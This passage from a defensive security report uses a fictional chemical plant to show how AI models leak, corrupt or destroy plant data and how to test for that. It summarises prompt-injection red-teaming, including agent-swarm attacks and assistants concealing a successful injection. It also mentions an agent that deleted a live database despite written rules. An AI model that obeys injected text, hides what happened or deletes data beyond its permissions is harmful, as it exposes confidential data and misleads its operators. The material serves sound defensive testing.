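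Of the companies, 31% reported unauthorised access to sensitive data (disclosure) and 29% reported a loss of data integrity (corruption). IBM (2025) says in its press release that 60% of the incidents led to compromised data. That is the sum of the two figures. If IBM added them, it double-counted any companies that suffered both kinds of loss, and the true share would be between 31% and 60%.

#### The 2026 edition

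IBM (2026) repeated the study with 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The share with an AI-related breach rose to 21%, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls. IBM and Ponemon draw a new sample each year, so the rise does not show that particular companies became less secure. The rise could also come from companies using more AI.

Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* defines an AI-related breach broadly, as one that compromises AI systems, training data or infrastructure. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were compromised connections to other software (APIs, applications or plug-ins) and badly configured cloud services. Many of these breaches probably needed no knowledge of machine learning.

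According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, model inversion was the most expensive type of attack, at an average of $6.07 million, followed by prompt injection at $5.89 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million, and Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* gives an average of $5.5 million for the industrial sector. Even the most common causes applied to only about 34 companies each, so a few costly breaches could change the ranking.

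The finding on access controls needs a comparison group, because most companies might lack such controls whether or not anyone attacks their models. Emerging Europe reports that only 40% of all the breached organisations in the 2026 edition applied access controls to AI models and data, which allows a rough comparison. If both questions measured the same thing, about half of the breached organisations without an AI-related breach lacked controls, against 92% of those with one. That gap is large enough to take seriously, but people who have just been through an AI breach may judge their own controls more harshly, and the study can't show that the missing controls caused the breaches.

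### What the incident collections contain

Public collections look more promising because they hold far more cases. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine of them, with counts updated to July 2026. Among the best known are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and a non-profit maintain, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI run by MITRE, the US organisation behind the CVE list of software flaws. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) made a third, small collection for *When Your AI Becomes a Target*. The largest set devoted to language models comes from *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which checks a well-known ranking of risks against incident data.

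| Collection | Entries | What it mostly holds |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident monitor | Over 16,600 | AI harms and hazards of every kind, from news and research |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Alleged harms and near-harms, with or without an attacker |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 or 68 | Attacks on AI systems, from news and research |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | AI security incidents, some not published before |
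| The OWASP analysis | 7,714 | Notices about flaws in software |

The two figures for ATLAS come from Bieringer and colleagues and from EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month, so one figure may be out of date. MITRE (2026) has also added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, because criminals do not necessarily use every listed technique.

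The large totals include many entries that are not confirmed attacks. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 cases from the AI Incident Database that involved systems in real use. The most common failures were unreliable outputs and bias, and both can happen without an attacker. In the OWASP analysis, 95% of the entries with a usable label came from databases of software vulnerabilities. Such an entry records a flaw, and often nobody knows whether anyone exploited it.

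Sorting the cases by route is unreliable too. When the OWASP analysis applied its categories to 46 incidents that other experts had collected, it reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. A precise share for "data loss through model inversion" based on these collections would therefore mostly reflect how one team labels incidents.

Detailed public accounts of six cases give more information about who attacked and how. Researchers found the EchoLeak and Triton flaws, and no theft through either is known. The Amazon Q attack destroyed nothing. The other three cases involved data loss. The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker, while in the remaining two cases criminals stole passwords and keys through Ray clusters and the LiteLLM package, which are ordinary software around the model.

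Six hand-picked cases can't show how often these attacks happen, but their pattern matches the 32 incidents Grosse and colleagues collected, many of which came from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practice. None of the six is a confirmed loss of industrial data, since the AstraZeneca release may not have come through LiteLLM. In the known thefts of plant data, attackers stole it through ordinary computers.

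### Why so few cases become public

Companies seldom have to tell the public about an attack on a model. Bieringer and colleagues note that most incident collections therefore depend on news articles rather than reports from the affected companies, and a quiet theft from a chemical plant rarely makes the news. The EU's AI Act should change this in part. According to Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, its duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2026. The duty covers only providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems to late 2027 and 2028. Incidents that companies do report may still not become public, as in the scheme MITRE (2024) set up for trusted contributors to exchange anonymised incident data among themselves.

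Many attacks on models are also hard to notice. A membership inference query looks like any other query, and an attacker who has the model file sends the owner no queries. In IBM's 2025 study, the attackers themselves revealed 19% of breaches, as a gang must do when it wants a ransom. A competitor who reconstructs a recipe has a strong reason to keep the attack secret.

By the time a company suspects an attack, the evidence may be gone. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly. In IBM's 2025 study, breaches took an average of 181 days to identify, about as long as the minimum retention period.

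Incident counts also depend on how investigators classify each case. If the doctored pump report had worked and Eastmoor's assistant had emailed out its process settings, investigators would have found a contractor's hijacked email account and a leaked document, and might well have filed the case as an email compromise. Grosse and colleagues faced the same problem with the six data breaches in their survey, which they assumed had nothing to do with machine learning but could not be sure. Classification can also make the count too high. IBM's total, for example, includes cloud misconfigurations that happened to expose an AI system.

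### Rare, or unnoticed?

The simplest explanation for so few recorded attacks on models is that they are rare. Pustozerova and colleagues take roughly this view of attacks optimised against a particular model. They cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain compromise, which take fewer resources and are more reliable. For example, an intruder who can already log in to Eastmoor's historian doesn't need to reconstruct its readings from the anomaly detector. Attackers also need an opportunity, and *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners worry little about these attacks because companies give outsiders little access to their models.

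This argument is weaker for assistants that read outside documents, and for a model like the forecaster, which every customer holds as a file.

The alternative is that attacks happen and go unrecorded. The number of public cases is a product:

public cases = attacks × share noticed × share traced to the model × share published

If victims noticed one attack in ten, traced one in five of those to the model and published one in ten of the traced cases, there would be one public case for every 500 attacks. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The lack of public cases is stronger evidence for some types of loss than for others. A company would almost certainly notice that its database was gone, so the lack of public cases is fairly good evidence that attackers seldom destroy plant data through a model. Victims might notice almost no disclosures of data, in which case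 the lack of public cases is very weak evidence that disclosure is rare. Corruption probably falls between the two, because a false reading may be discovered when a product fails.

Better evidence would measure each term separately. Companies could stage attacks on their own models without warning the security staff and count how many the staff noticed. If they noticed nine in ten, an empty incident log would be some evidence that attacks were rare. Investigators could check a random sample of ordinary breaches for signs that the intruder had used a model, to estimate how many cases are misclassified. Suppliers that run models as a service could search old query logs for the patterns that copying and inference attacks produce.

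None of this would detect an attacker who works on a copy of the forecaster in private. To detect that kind of attack, Eastmoor could add a few invented but plausible records to the data it sends the supplier, and to nothing else. If those records later turned up in a competitor's hands, the leak must have come from the supplier's training data or from the model.

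## How to test a model and document its security

Incident records can't show whether Eastmoor's own models leak data, so Eastmoor has to test them. The right tests depend on what data each model was trained on and what it can access, so a security review should begin by recording both.

### The inventory

| | Failure forecaster | Anomaly detector | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records from forty customer sites | Readings from Eastmoor's reactors | The developer's text; no Eastmoor documents |
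| Can read | Readings that the historian sends it | Live temperatures, pressures and flows | Manuals, drawings, work orders, contractors' reports |
| Who can query it | Eastmoor's engineers, and every customer with the file | Operators, and programs on the same part of the network | Technicians, and indirectly anyone whose documents reach the store |
| Can write or delete | Its own table of forecasts | The alarm log and its labels in the historian | Emails to suppliers |
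| Outputs go to | Maintenance planners | Operators, batch records, the next training set | Technicians, work orders |

The reviewer should take these entries from account settings and network logs, because people tend to describe what a connection is for and forget what else it allows. An inventory that listed only each connection's purpose would not have shown that PocketOS's access token could delete the live database.

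A reviewer can easily stop tracing a model's outputs too early. One who followed the detector's labels only to the operators' screens would miss that the labels are also added to the next training set, and so would see no reason to test for poisoning.

### From the inventory to the tests

| Inventory entry | Test | Measure | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from confidential records | Membership inference on each site and on planted records | True-positive rate at 1% false positives; lower bound on ε | At most 5%; no higher than the supplier's claimed ε |
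| Reads data an intruder could alter | Evasion through one controller, by a tester who knows the defence | Acts of sabotage detected | 27 of 30 |
| Learns from stored readings | Retraining on contaminated data | Fall in F1; attack readings missed after clean training | At most 0.10; at most 35% |
| Arrives as a file | Signature check and isolated loading | Altered copies accepted; unexpected connections | None |
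| Can write or delete | Forbidden changes attempted from the model's own account | Attempts that succeed | None |
| Reads outsiders' text | Repeated prompt injection | Attacks that succeed | None in 300 |

These pass marks are only examples. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how the model is used. Each plant has to choose its own marks and should do so before testing, or it will be tempted to set them just below the model's scores.

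### Auditing what a model reveals

The supplier of the forecaster knows which sites' records it used and can retrain the model as often as it likes. It can therefore measure leakage under conditions that no outside attacker has. One way is to plant a site:

1. The supplier invents the records of an extra site. Auditors call planted data of this kind a canary.
2. It trains the forecaster many times and adds the canary site in a random half of the runs.
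3. It uses some of the trained models to choose an attack and a threshold, and then fixes both.
4. On the remaining models, it counts how often the attack reports the canary site as a member, both when the site was in the training data and when it wasn't.

The supplier should also attack the forty real sites, scoring each site's whole history together, because a canary may not resemble any of them.

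The measured leakage depends heavily on the choice of attack. When Johansson and colleagues attacked N-HiTS on the electricity data, one method identified from 21% to 73% of customers, depending on how it measured the forecast error. A supplier that tried only the weakest version would report less than a third of the leakage that the strongest version found. But choosing the best version after the final count exaggerates leakage, since one of many attacks will do well by luck, so the supplier chooses the attack in step 3, before the final count.

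#### From attack rates to a lower bound on ε

Rearranging the limit that differential privacy places on membership inference gives the smallest ε that is consistent with the result:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the attack has a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and δ is negligible, this gives ln 20, or about 3.0. Both rates are estimated from a limited number of trials, so the auditor allows for sampling error by using the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, calculate these with the Clopper-Pearson method, which works directly from the binomial distribution. The table uses the same method for three invented results, with 97.5% confidence in each rate and therefore at least 95% confidence in the bound.

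| What the attack flags | ε from the raw rates | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 models with the canary site, 10 of 1,000 without | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 of the 40 real sites, none of 40 outside sites | No finite value | 0.03 |
| All 40 real sites, none of 40 outside sites | No finite value | 2.3 |

With only forty sites and one model, even a perfect attack can't prove that ε is above 2.3, and a fairly successful one proves almost nothing. A low bound from such a test is therefore not evidence of strong privacy. If the model is small enough, training it thousands of times solves the problem. For larger models, *UniAud* (2025) describes an audit that needs only one training run.

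An audit can also understate leakage if its canaries are too ordinary. Aketi and colleagues at Meta audited a synthetic-text generator with a theoretical ε of about 1.7. With canaries taken from real users' text, the strongest attack gave lower bounds on ε of 0.56 and 0.68 on two datasets. Canaries made of random strings raised the bound to about 1.1 on both. For a forecaster, an ordinary canary would be a record of a compressor running steadily, and an extreme one would be a failure pattern that no site has ever recorded. The supplier should plant both, using the ordinary canary to measure the risk to a typical site and the extreme one to get closer to the worst case.

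The auditor should first check that the lower bound on ε and the supplier's claimed ε apply to the same unit of data. A bound of 2.3 for a whole site is compatible with a claimed ε of 1 for a single window. If the units match and the bound exceeds the claimed ε, the claim is false at the stated level of confidence, as *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) sets out. A bound that doesn't exceed the claimed ε doesn't confirm the claim, because a better attack might raise the bound. A violation may come from a programming error in the software that adds the noise, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) covers auditing such software.

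Audit tools also differ in what they report. One method in *PrivacyGuard* (2025) gives the highest upper confidence limit across all thresholds as its "empirical epsilon". This is a cautious estimate of leakage, but it can't disprove a supplier's claim.

### Attacks on the detector's inputs and training data

Eastmoor needs a simulator or recordings of staged sabotage to test the anomaly detector against false readings. The tester gets the detector's file and a description of every defence around it, and may change only the readings that pass through one controller. The altered readings must stay within each sensor's range, change no faster than the real process could, and agree with the readings the tester can't alter.

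Test results depend on what the tester knows about the defence and which signals they can change. A weak detector can look strong if the tester doesn't know about the defence, and a reasonable one can look useless if the tester can rewrite every signal in the plant.

Eastmoor should count the whole acts of sabotage that the detector catches before they do harm, rather than counting single readings. But thirty acts is a small sample, so a detector that catches 27 of them could still be missing up to 24% of such attacks, at 95% confidence.

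For poisoning, Eastmoor can use the public code from Ozbek and colleagues to repeat the retraining test they ran on the water-treatment data. Only three of their eleven detectors would meet both pass marks in the table: PCA, the one-class SVM and a histogram-based detector.

The kind of contamination matters as well as the amount. Ozbek and colleagues also tested an attack that added only the attack records closest to the average normal record. In small amounts, these records often did less damage than randomly chosen attack records, but larger amounts badly weakened several detectors. A plant that tested only a small number of these lookalike records could therefore approve a detector that would fail if a careless data export mixed random attack records into its training data.

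The test is quick enough to repeat at every retraining. Ozbek and colleagues trained each detector three times under each of twelve combinations of contamination type and amount. At their reported training times, those 36 runs take under a minute for PCA and about an hour and a half for the LSTM autoencoder.

### Files and permissions

Eastmoor checks the supplier's signature before loading a new forecaster file. It should also change one byte in a copy of the file and try to load the altered copy. If the software records a failed check but loads the copy anyway, the signature gives no protection.

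Eastmoor then loads the genuine file on an isolated machine that holds a fake password. The machine records every file the model opens and every connection it attempts. The model should process several days of readings there, because some models load further code only when someone uses them. The model fails the test if it attempts to read the password or contact an outside address.

Permissions are simple to test. An engineer logs in with the model's account and tries to change and delete a dummy record that Eastmoor created for the test. Using a real record would be unwise because the attempt may succeed.

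### Prompt-injection trials

The office assistant needs a different kind of test, one that repeats each attack, because the same attack can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Eastmoor should run these trials on a copy of the whole system, with the real filters and permissions but with dummy documents and an email tool that delivers only to a test mailbox.

Testers first choose where to plant the text. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested one language model and used only places that an outsider could reasonably reach and that had room for a long message. At Eastmoor, a contractor's report meets both conditions, but a drawing that only employees can edit does not.

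Each trial also needs a result that software can check, such as an email containing a marked phrase or a false pressure limit in a work order. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that checked each attack in up to two ways. A program looked for the forbidden action, and in most scenarios a language model then judged whether the assistant's final answer hid what had happened. Eastmoor should record both results, because a technician may stop an attack if the assistant mentions it, but not if the assistant conceals it.

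The competition drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of working attacks. Participants knew more than most outsiders would, including the exact action they had to trigger, and Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper limit for one-turn attacks of this kind.

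A fixed collection of old attacks is a poor test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that developers had generally designed and tested basic defences against fixed, handwritten injections. It recommends adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since automated such attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), they used sixteen AI agents that shared notes and copied each other's best attempts. The agents had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

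| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted through 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted through all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon did much better on Gray Swan's public tracker, but this test was harsher. The agents' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so a model couldn't refuse them for looking dangerous, and the team switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. Even so, Eastmoor should assume that a determined attacker will do better than a public benchmark suggests.

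### What a clean result proves

Suppose Eastmoor runs 300 independent injection trials and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 1%, because an attack that works 1% of the time has a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If an attack fails in all *n* trials, and *n* is above about 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate is roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who got 10,000 hostile documents into Eastmoor's store would succeed about 100 times.

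A single successful injection may be enough to lose a recipe. To have at most a 5% chance of any success among those 10,000 documents, Eastmoor would need a success rate of about 0.0005% or less. Showing that would take nearly 600,000 trials without a success, which is more than any plant will run. Injection trials are useful for comparing models and finding weak points, but they can't justify giving an assistant both access to recipes and an open route for sending them out.

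The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Running 30 attacks ten times each gives closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and if no attack succeeds in 30 trials, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

More seriously, the limit applies only to the kind of attacker tested. In the main comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, three weaker attacking models all failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts per scenario. With 15,000 failed attempts per attacker, the rule of three would put each one's success rate below 0.02%. But a stronger attacker succeeded in 13 of the same scenarios within 150 attempts.

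A test may also find no vulnerability because the test itself is faulty. This happened when Valadi and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from the training updates of the YOLOv8-nano detector. The signal that guides the reconstruction varied by only about one part in ten billion, so attacks that used ordinary single-precision arithmetic failed because of rounding. With double precision, the researchers found that the model was vulnerable in one training mode.

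Eastmoor can guard against this by including a case where the attack should work. A privacy auditor can train one forecaster on a handful of sites for far too long, so that it memorises them. An injection tester can include an old model with no filter. If the attacks fail in these cases too, their failure on the real system is not evidence that it is secure.

### An assurance case for the forecaster

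Someone at Eastmoor has to decide whether this evidence is good enough. An assurance case is a written argument that a system is secure, with evidence for each claim. Engineers have long used the same kind of document for safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works.

Hawkins recommends stating the top claim as something to investigate and defining each of its terms. For the forecaster, the claim might be "Version 7 of the failure forecaster, as installed at Eastmoor, adds only an acceptable risk of data loss." "Version 7" means the file with one recorded checksum. "As installed" means running on an isolated server that receives readings from the historian but has no login to it. "Acceptable" means the forecaster meets the pass marks that Eastmoor's management approved before the tests.

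The table gives the rest of the case, with invented results.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: people with the model file can't tell that Eastmoor's records were used | The attack found the canary site in 20% of models at 1% false positives. **Fails** the 5% mark | The canary may leak less than a rare real failure; nobody has tried to reconstruct readings |
| Disclosure: the server can't send readings out | The firewall blocked every test message during a 30-day trial | An administrator could open the firewall |
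| Corruption: the forecaster can't falsify measured data | Attempts to change a dummy record failed; forecasts go into a separate table | A planner could copy a false forecast into a work order; another site could poison the training data |
| Destruction: the forecaster can't delete or lock plant data | Attempts to delete a dummy record failed; staff restored the historian from a backup | The server's administrator password may also work on the historian |

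This evidence doesn't support the top claim, because the first sub-claim fails. Eastmoor could ask the supplier to protect whole sites in the next version, or to leave Eastmoor's records out. Neither step would recall version 7 from the thirty-nine other sites that have it. Eastmoor might still decide to use the forecaster, reasoning that the leak has already happened and running its own copy doesn't make it worse. In that case, it should narrow the top claim to exclude this disclosure, and a named manager should sign for the decision.

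Hawkins also advises separating claims about the system from reasons to trust the evidence. Here, the 20% result supports a claim about the forecaster, and whether the canary was realistic affects how far to trust the audit. Mixing the two makes the argument long and the main risks hard to see.

An assurance case goes out of date when the system changes. *E-LENS* (2025) notes that machine-learning development is iterative, so the case needs continual updates as datasets and performance change. Eastmoor can save work by listing in advance which events reopen which claims:

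- Retraining, or the addition or removal of a customer site, reopens the leakage and poisoning evidence. It also produces a new file, which needs the file tests.
- A new data connection, such as a dashboard that lets office staff query the forecaster, reopens every sub-claim, because it may change who can reach the server and what the server can reach.
- A change to the forecaster's account or its server's passwords reopens the claims on corruption and destruction.
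- A stronger published attack, a flaw in the software that loads the model, or a break-in at the supplier reopens whatever evidence depended on it.

### The risk of one-sided evidence

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence in its favour and overlook the rest. The method's best-known critic is Leveson (*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, 2011), and Hawkins lists this confirmation bias among the problems she has raised. The others are that engineers write the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer change anything, and that they treat it as paperwork.

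Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He concluded that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft.

Even supporters of safety cases take the charge of bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says research has shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

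*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that engineers systematically look for reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and document them as they do hazards. It describes outside reviewers as a good defence against bias but says they usually arrive late. The engineers must refute each defeater, reduce its effect or accept it as a residual doubt, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains. The method gives no general threshold for how much confidence is enough.

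Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard form for recording each doubt. An entry for Eastmoor's forecaster might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | The canary site was too ordinary to show the worst leakage |
| Who raised it? | An outside privacy tester |
| When? | During the audit of version 7, before installation |
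| Where does it apply? | The claim that people with the file can't tell that Eastmoor's records were used |
| Why does it matter? | Eastmoor's compressor once failed in a way that no other site has recorded |
| How will Eastmoor deal with it? | Repeat the audit with a canary based on that failure; check again if a new type of failure occurs |

The form also has room for objections and replies, including doubts the team rejected. A later reviewer can then check whether the reason for rejecting a doubt still holds, for instance after the supplier changes the model.

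Counting resolved doubts is a poor way to judge the result. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that counts how many defeaters, or doubts, have been resolved out of the total, such as 9 out of 10, and notes that other researchers have pointed out its limitations. One is that the measure ignores how serious each doubt is. In Eastmoor's case, the unresolved doubt could be a shared administrator password that lets an intruder delete the historian, which would matter far more than the other nine.

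There is little evidence yet on whether recording doubts makes people less biased. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two example systems and left studies with users to future work. A team could also fill in the cards with weak objections that are easy to answer.

Eastmoor can make that harder with a countercase, an idea from *Assurance 2.0* in which someone argues for the opposite of the top claim. A reviewer from outside the project would get the model file and a realistic budget, and would try to show that a competitor could use the file to learn something useful about Eastmoor's production.

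## Controls around the model, and the standards and laws that require them

No test can prove that Eastmoor's models will never be fooled, so the plant also needs controls that limit the loss when an attack succeeds. These controls come mainly from the December 2025 guidance by CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and their partners. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US departments and agencies, adds detail on networks, accounts and backups but doesn't discuss AI models. Zero trust means checking every access request, even from inside the network, on the assumption that an intruder has already got in.

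| Control | Disclosure | Corruption | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant sends data out; model can't reach in | Little effect | Protects records inside the plant | Protects records inside the plant |
| One-way hardware | Little effect | Same, even if someone misconfigures a firewall | Same, even if someone misconfigures a firewall |
| Narrow permissions | Limit what the model can read | Limit what it can change | Limit what it can delete |
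| Human approval for deletion | No effect | Little effect | Stops a single bad command |
| Logs of outgoing data | Reveal a leak and what it contained | Little effect | No effect |
| Separate backups with restore drills | No effect | Help if a copy predates the tampering | Restore the data |
| Fallback without the model | Lets staff switch off a leaking model | Keeps false outputs out of decisions | Keeps the plant running during repairs |

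### Sending data out of the plant

CISA and its partners prefer that the plant push data out to the model, to avoid leaving intruders a route into the plant. Eastmoor's historian sends data to the forecaster this way.

They also suggest sending only the features or summaries that the model needs. If the historian stores one reading per second and the forecaster works with hourly averages, sending the averages cuts the number of values by a factor of 3,600. It also removes the minute-by-minute pattern of heating and cooling, which may be the most secret part of a recipe. Data bound for the office network should pass through an audited staging buffer, a server that holds the data so staff can check what is leaving.

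A firewall can enforce one-way traffic, but only while its rules are correct. A data diode enforces it in hardware, for instance with a fibre link that has a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the office end. An intruder in the office then can't send a delete command to the historian through that link, even with stolen passwords. The receiver also can't request a lost reading again, so the software has to handle gaps in the data.

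An outward-facing diode doesn't prevent disclosure, because it lets data travel outward. Once the readings reach the forecasting server, only restrictions on that server can keep them from going further. A diode also doesn't suit the anomaly detector, which has to send labels back to the historian and alarms to the operators, so Eastmoor has to rely on permissions for that model.

### Permissions and approval for deletion

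Some control equipment lets engineers set read and write permissions for individual data points, and CISA's April guide recommends using them. Eastmoor could apply the same idea to its historian. The detector's account would be allowed to add labels to its own table, but not to change existing labels or the temperature readings. An intruder who took over the detector could still add new false labels but could not alter earlier ones.

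The guide also advises against connecting the login systems of the office and the plant, because intruders can use shared passwords to move between them. Eastmoor's assurance case did not establish whether the forecaster's administrator password also works on the historian. Separate login systems with different passwords would remove that doubt.

Suppliers should connect only during agreed maintenance periods and only through a jump host, a hardened computer that all remote users must go through. The jump host can require a second proof of identity and record each session, even when the old equipment behind it can't.

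Strict permissions can be dangerous in a plant because an operator who can't log in during an emergency can't make the process safe. The April guide therefore calls for emergency accounts that expire and are closely audited. Models should not be able to use these accounts.

CISA and its partners want people involved in critical decisions, and they suggest passing a model's recommendations through the plant's existing change procedure. For stored data, this would mean that a model may propose a deletion, but a person has to carry it out from an account the model can't reach. The historian has to enforce this, because written rules didn't stop PocketOS's agent.

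An approval rule has to cover overwriting readings and shortening the retention period, as well as deleting data. An agent could replace a year of readings with zeros, or cut the retention period from ten years to one day, after which the historian would automatically delete everything older. Each approval request also needs to state the effect in plain terms, such as "removes all readings from reactor 2 since March". People will stop reading the requests if they get fifty a day, so Eastmoor should require approval only for actions it can't easily undo.

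### Logs of outgoing data

CISA and its partners recommend recording which system sent data out and under which identity, and inspecting the prompts and outputs of AI systems for sensitive content. The model needs its own identity, because if Eastmoor's assistant sent email from a technician's account, the log would show the technician as the sender.

Such logs are commonly used to raise alarms for unusually large transfers, but these alarms are better at detecting stolen databases than stolen recipes. Suppose the assistant sends 200 emails a day averaging 20 kilobytes, or about 4 megabytes in total. A 3-kilobyte recipe adds less than 0.1% to that, too little to trigger a volume alarm. An alarm for any address the assistant has never used before is much more likely to detect the theft.

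Even if nobody reads a log in time to prevent a loss, Eastmoor can use it to find out which documents it has lost and whom it needs to warn. The agencies also advise recording a model's inputs and outputs with their times, so that engineers can trace the labels that depended on a false reading. But such a log becomes another copy of the plant's data and needs the same protection as the historian. The April guide adds that logs of privileged sessions should leave the plant network by a one-way route, so that nobody can enter the network through the log server.

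### Backups and restore drills

The readings in a historian aren't enough to restore a plant. According to CISA's April guide, recovery also needs operating-system settings, application software with its licences, control logic, input and output lists, and start-up values. Some historians store part of this engineering data, but the guide warns against treating them as a substitute for dedicated backups. Some older devices can't produce a complete backup, so the plant must keep printed logic and specification sheets from which engineers can restore them.

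Backups have to be out of reach of any account that can delete the original data. PocketOS's known backups were within reach of such an account. A restore drill shows whether a backup works, and the April guide recommends running one regularly on a development system. For plants without a development system, it suggests comparing checksums. A matching checksum shows only that the copy has not changed since it was made, so it will still match if the readings were already false at that point.

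Backups are a weaker remedy for corruption than for destruction, because someone has to know when the tampering began and still have a copy from before that date. If a plant's staff take six months to notice, about the average in IBM's 2025 study, and keep only the last thirty nightly backups, they will have overwritten every clean copy. Eastmoor can keep one backup a month for several years at little cost. These backups should include each version of the anomaly detector and its training data, so that engineers can restore a model from before the poisoning.

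### Working without the model

CISA and its partners ask plants to set thresholds at which an AI-enabled process reverts to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend that plants' incident plans include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system. A fallback lets staff switch off a suspect model at once, although it doesn't protect stored data by itself. If production depends on the model, managers will be tempted to leave it running while they investigate, and any leak or falsification will continue.

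At Eastmoor, fixed temperature limits in the reactor controllers can substitute for the anomaly detector. They will miss subtle faults, but an attacker can't poison them through training data. Maintenance planners can schedule compressor service by running hours instead of forecasts, taking the hours from the mechanical counter on each machine in case the historian's figures are false. Technicians can go back to the original manuals.

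The guidance warns that operators who rely on AI may lose manual skills, and it recommends training them to check a model's output with separate sensors or their own senses. An occasional shift with the detector switched off would test both the skills and the equipment.

### What the agencies ask of vendors

Much of this depends on suppliers, because manufacturers now build AI into control equipment and some of that equipment needs an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners tell plants to demand that vendors:

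- describe every AI feature in the contract, list the software components and disclose where the models run;
- report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take an inappropriate action, as well as ordinary security flaws;
- accept a policy on how they may use the plant's data, covering where they store the data, which routes the data take and how they encrypt them;
- explain whether the product can work on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud; and
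- let the operator switch AI features on and off.

These demands are sensible, and the data policy is the most useful for Eastmoor because it could bar the supplier from training on Eastmoor's readings. But none of them would require the vendor to measure how much training data a finished model retains, which is what Eastmoor most needs to know about the forecaster. The guidance's recommendations are also all voluntary, and a small plant may lack the bargaining power to make a vendor accept them. Five of the six named companies that contributed to the guidance sell network or security products, so they could benefit from its many recommendations for monitoring tools.

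The agencies also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. They tell operators to judge how far those standards apply to a plant, and warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

### Do zones and conduits leave little risk?

The best-known security standard for industrial plants is IEC 62443, a series from the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the expressly permitted connections between zones. All other connections stay blocked.

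Scott Reynolds, a former president of the ISA, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that companies following these standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". He argues that the network will block the AI from communicating outside its zone unless the owner allows it.

This is right for some attacks. Suppose a new controller contains a model that sends readings to its manufacturer without telling the owner. The connection fails in a properly zoned plant, even if nobody knew the model was there. The infected LiteLLM package would also have failed to send out passwords from a zone with no route to the internet. Zoning, like the isolated loading described earlier, works without anyone having to detect the attack.

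But a model is useful only if it can receive data and return answers, so every working model has at least one permitted connection. Data can leave through that connection in several ways:

- **Answers.** Membership inference and model extraction use ordinary queries and ordinary replies. If Eastmoor lets office staff query the forecaster, the conduit will carry an attacker's queries from an office computer as readily as anyone else's.
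- **Updates.** In federated learning, the plant sends parameter changes to the supplier through an approved conduit, and those changes can contain recoverable records. A tampered model file also comes in through the approved route for updates.
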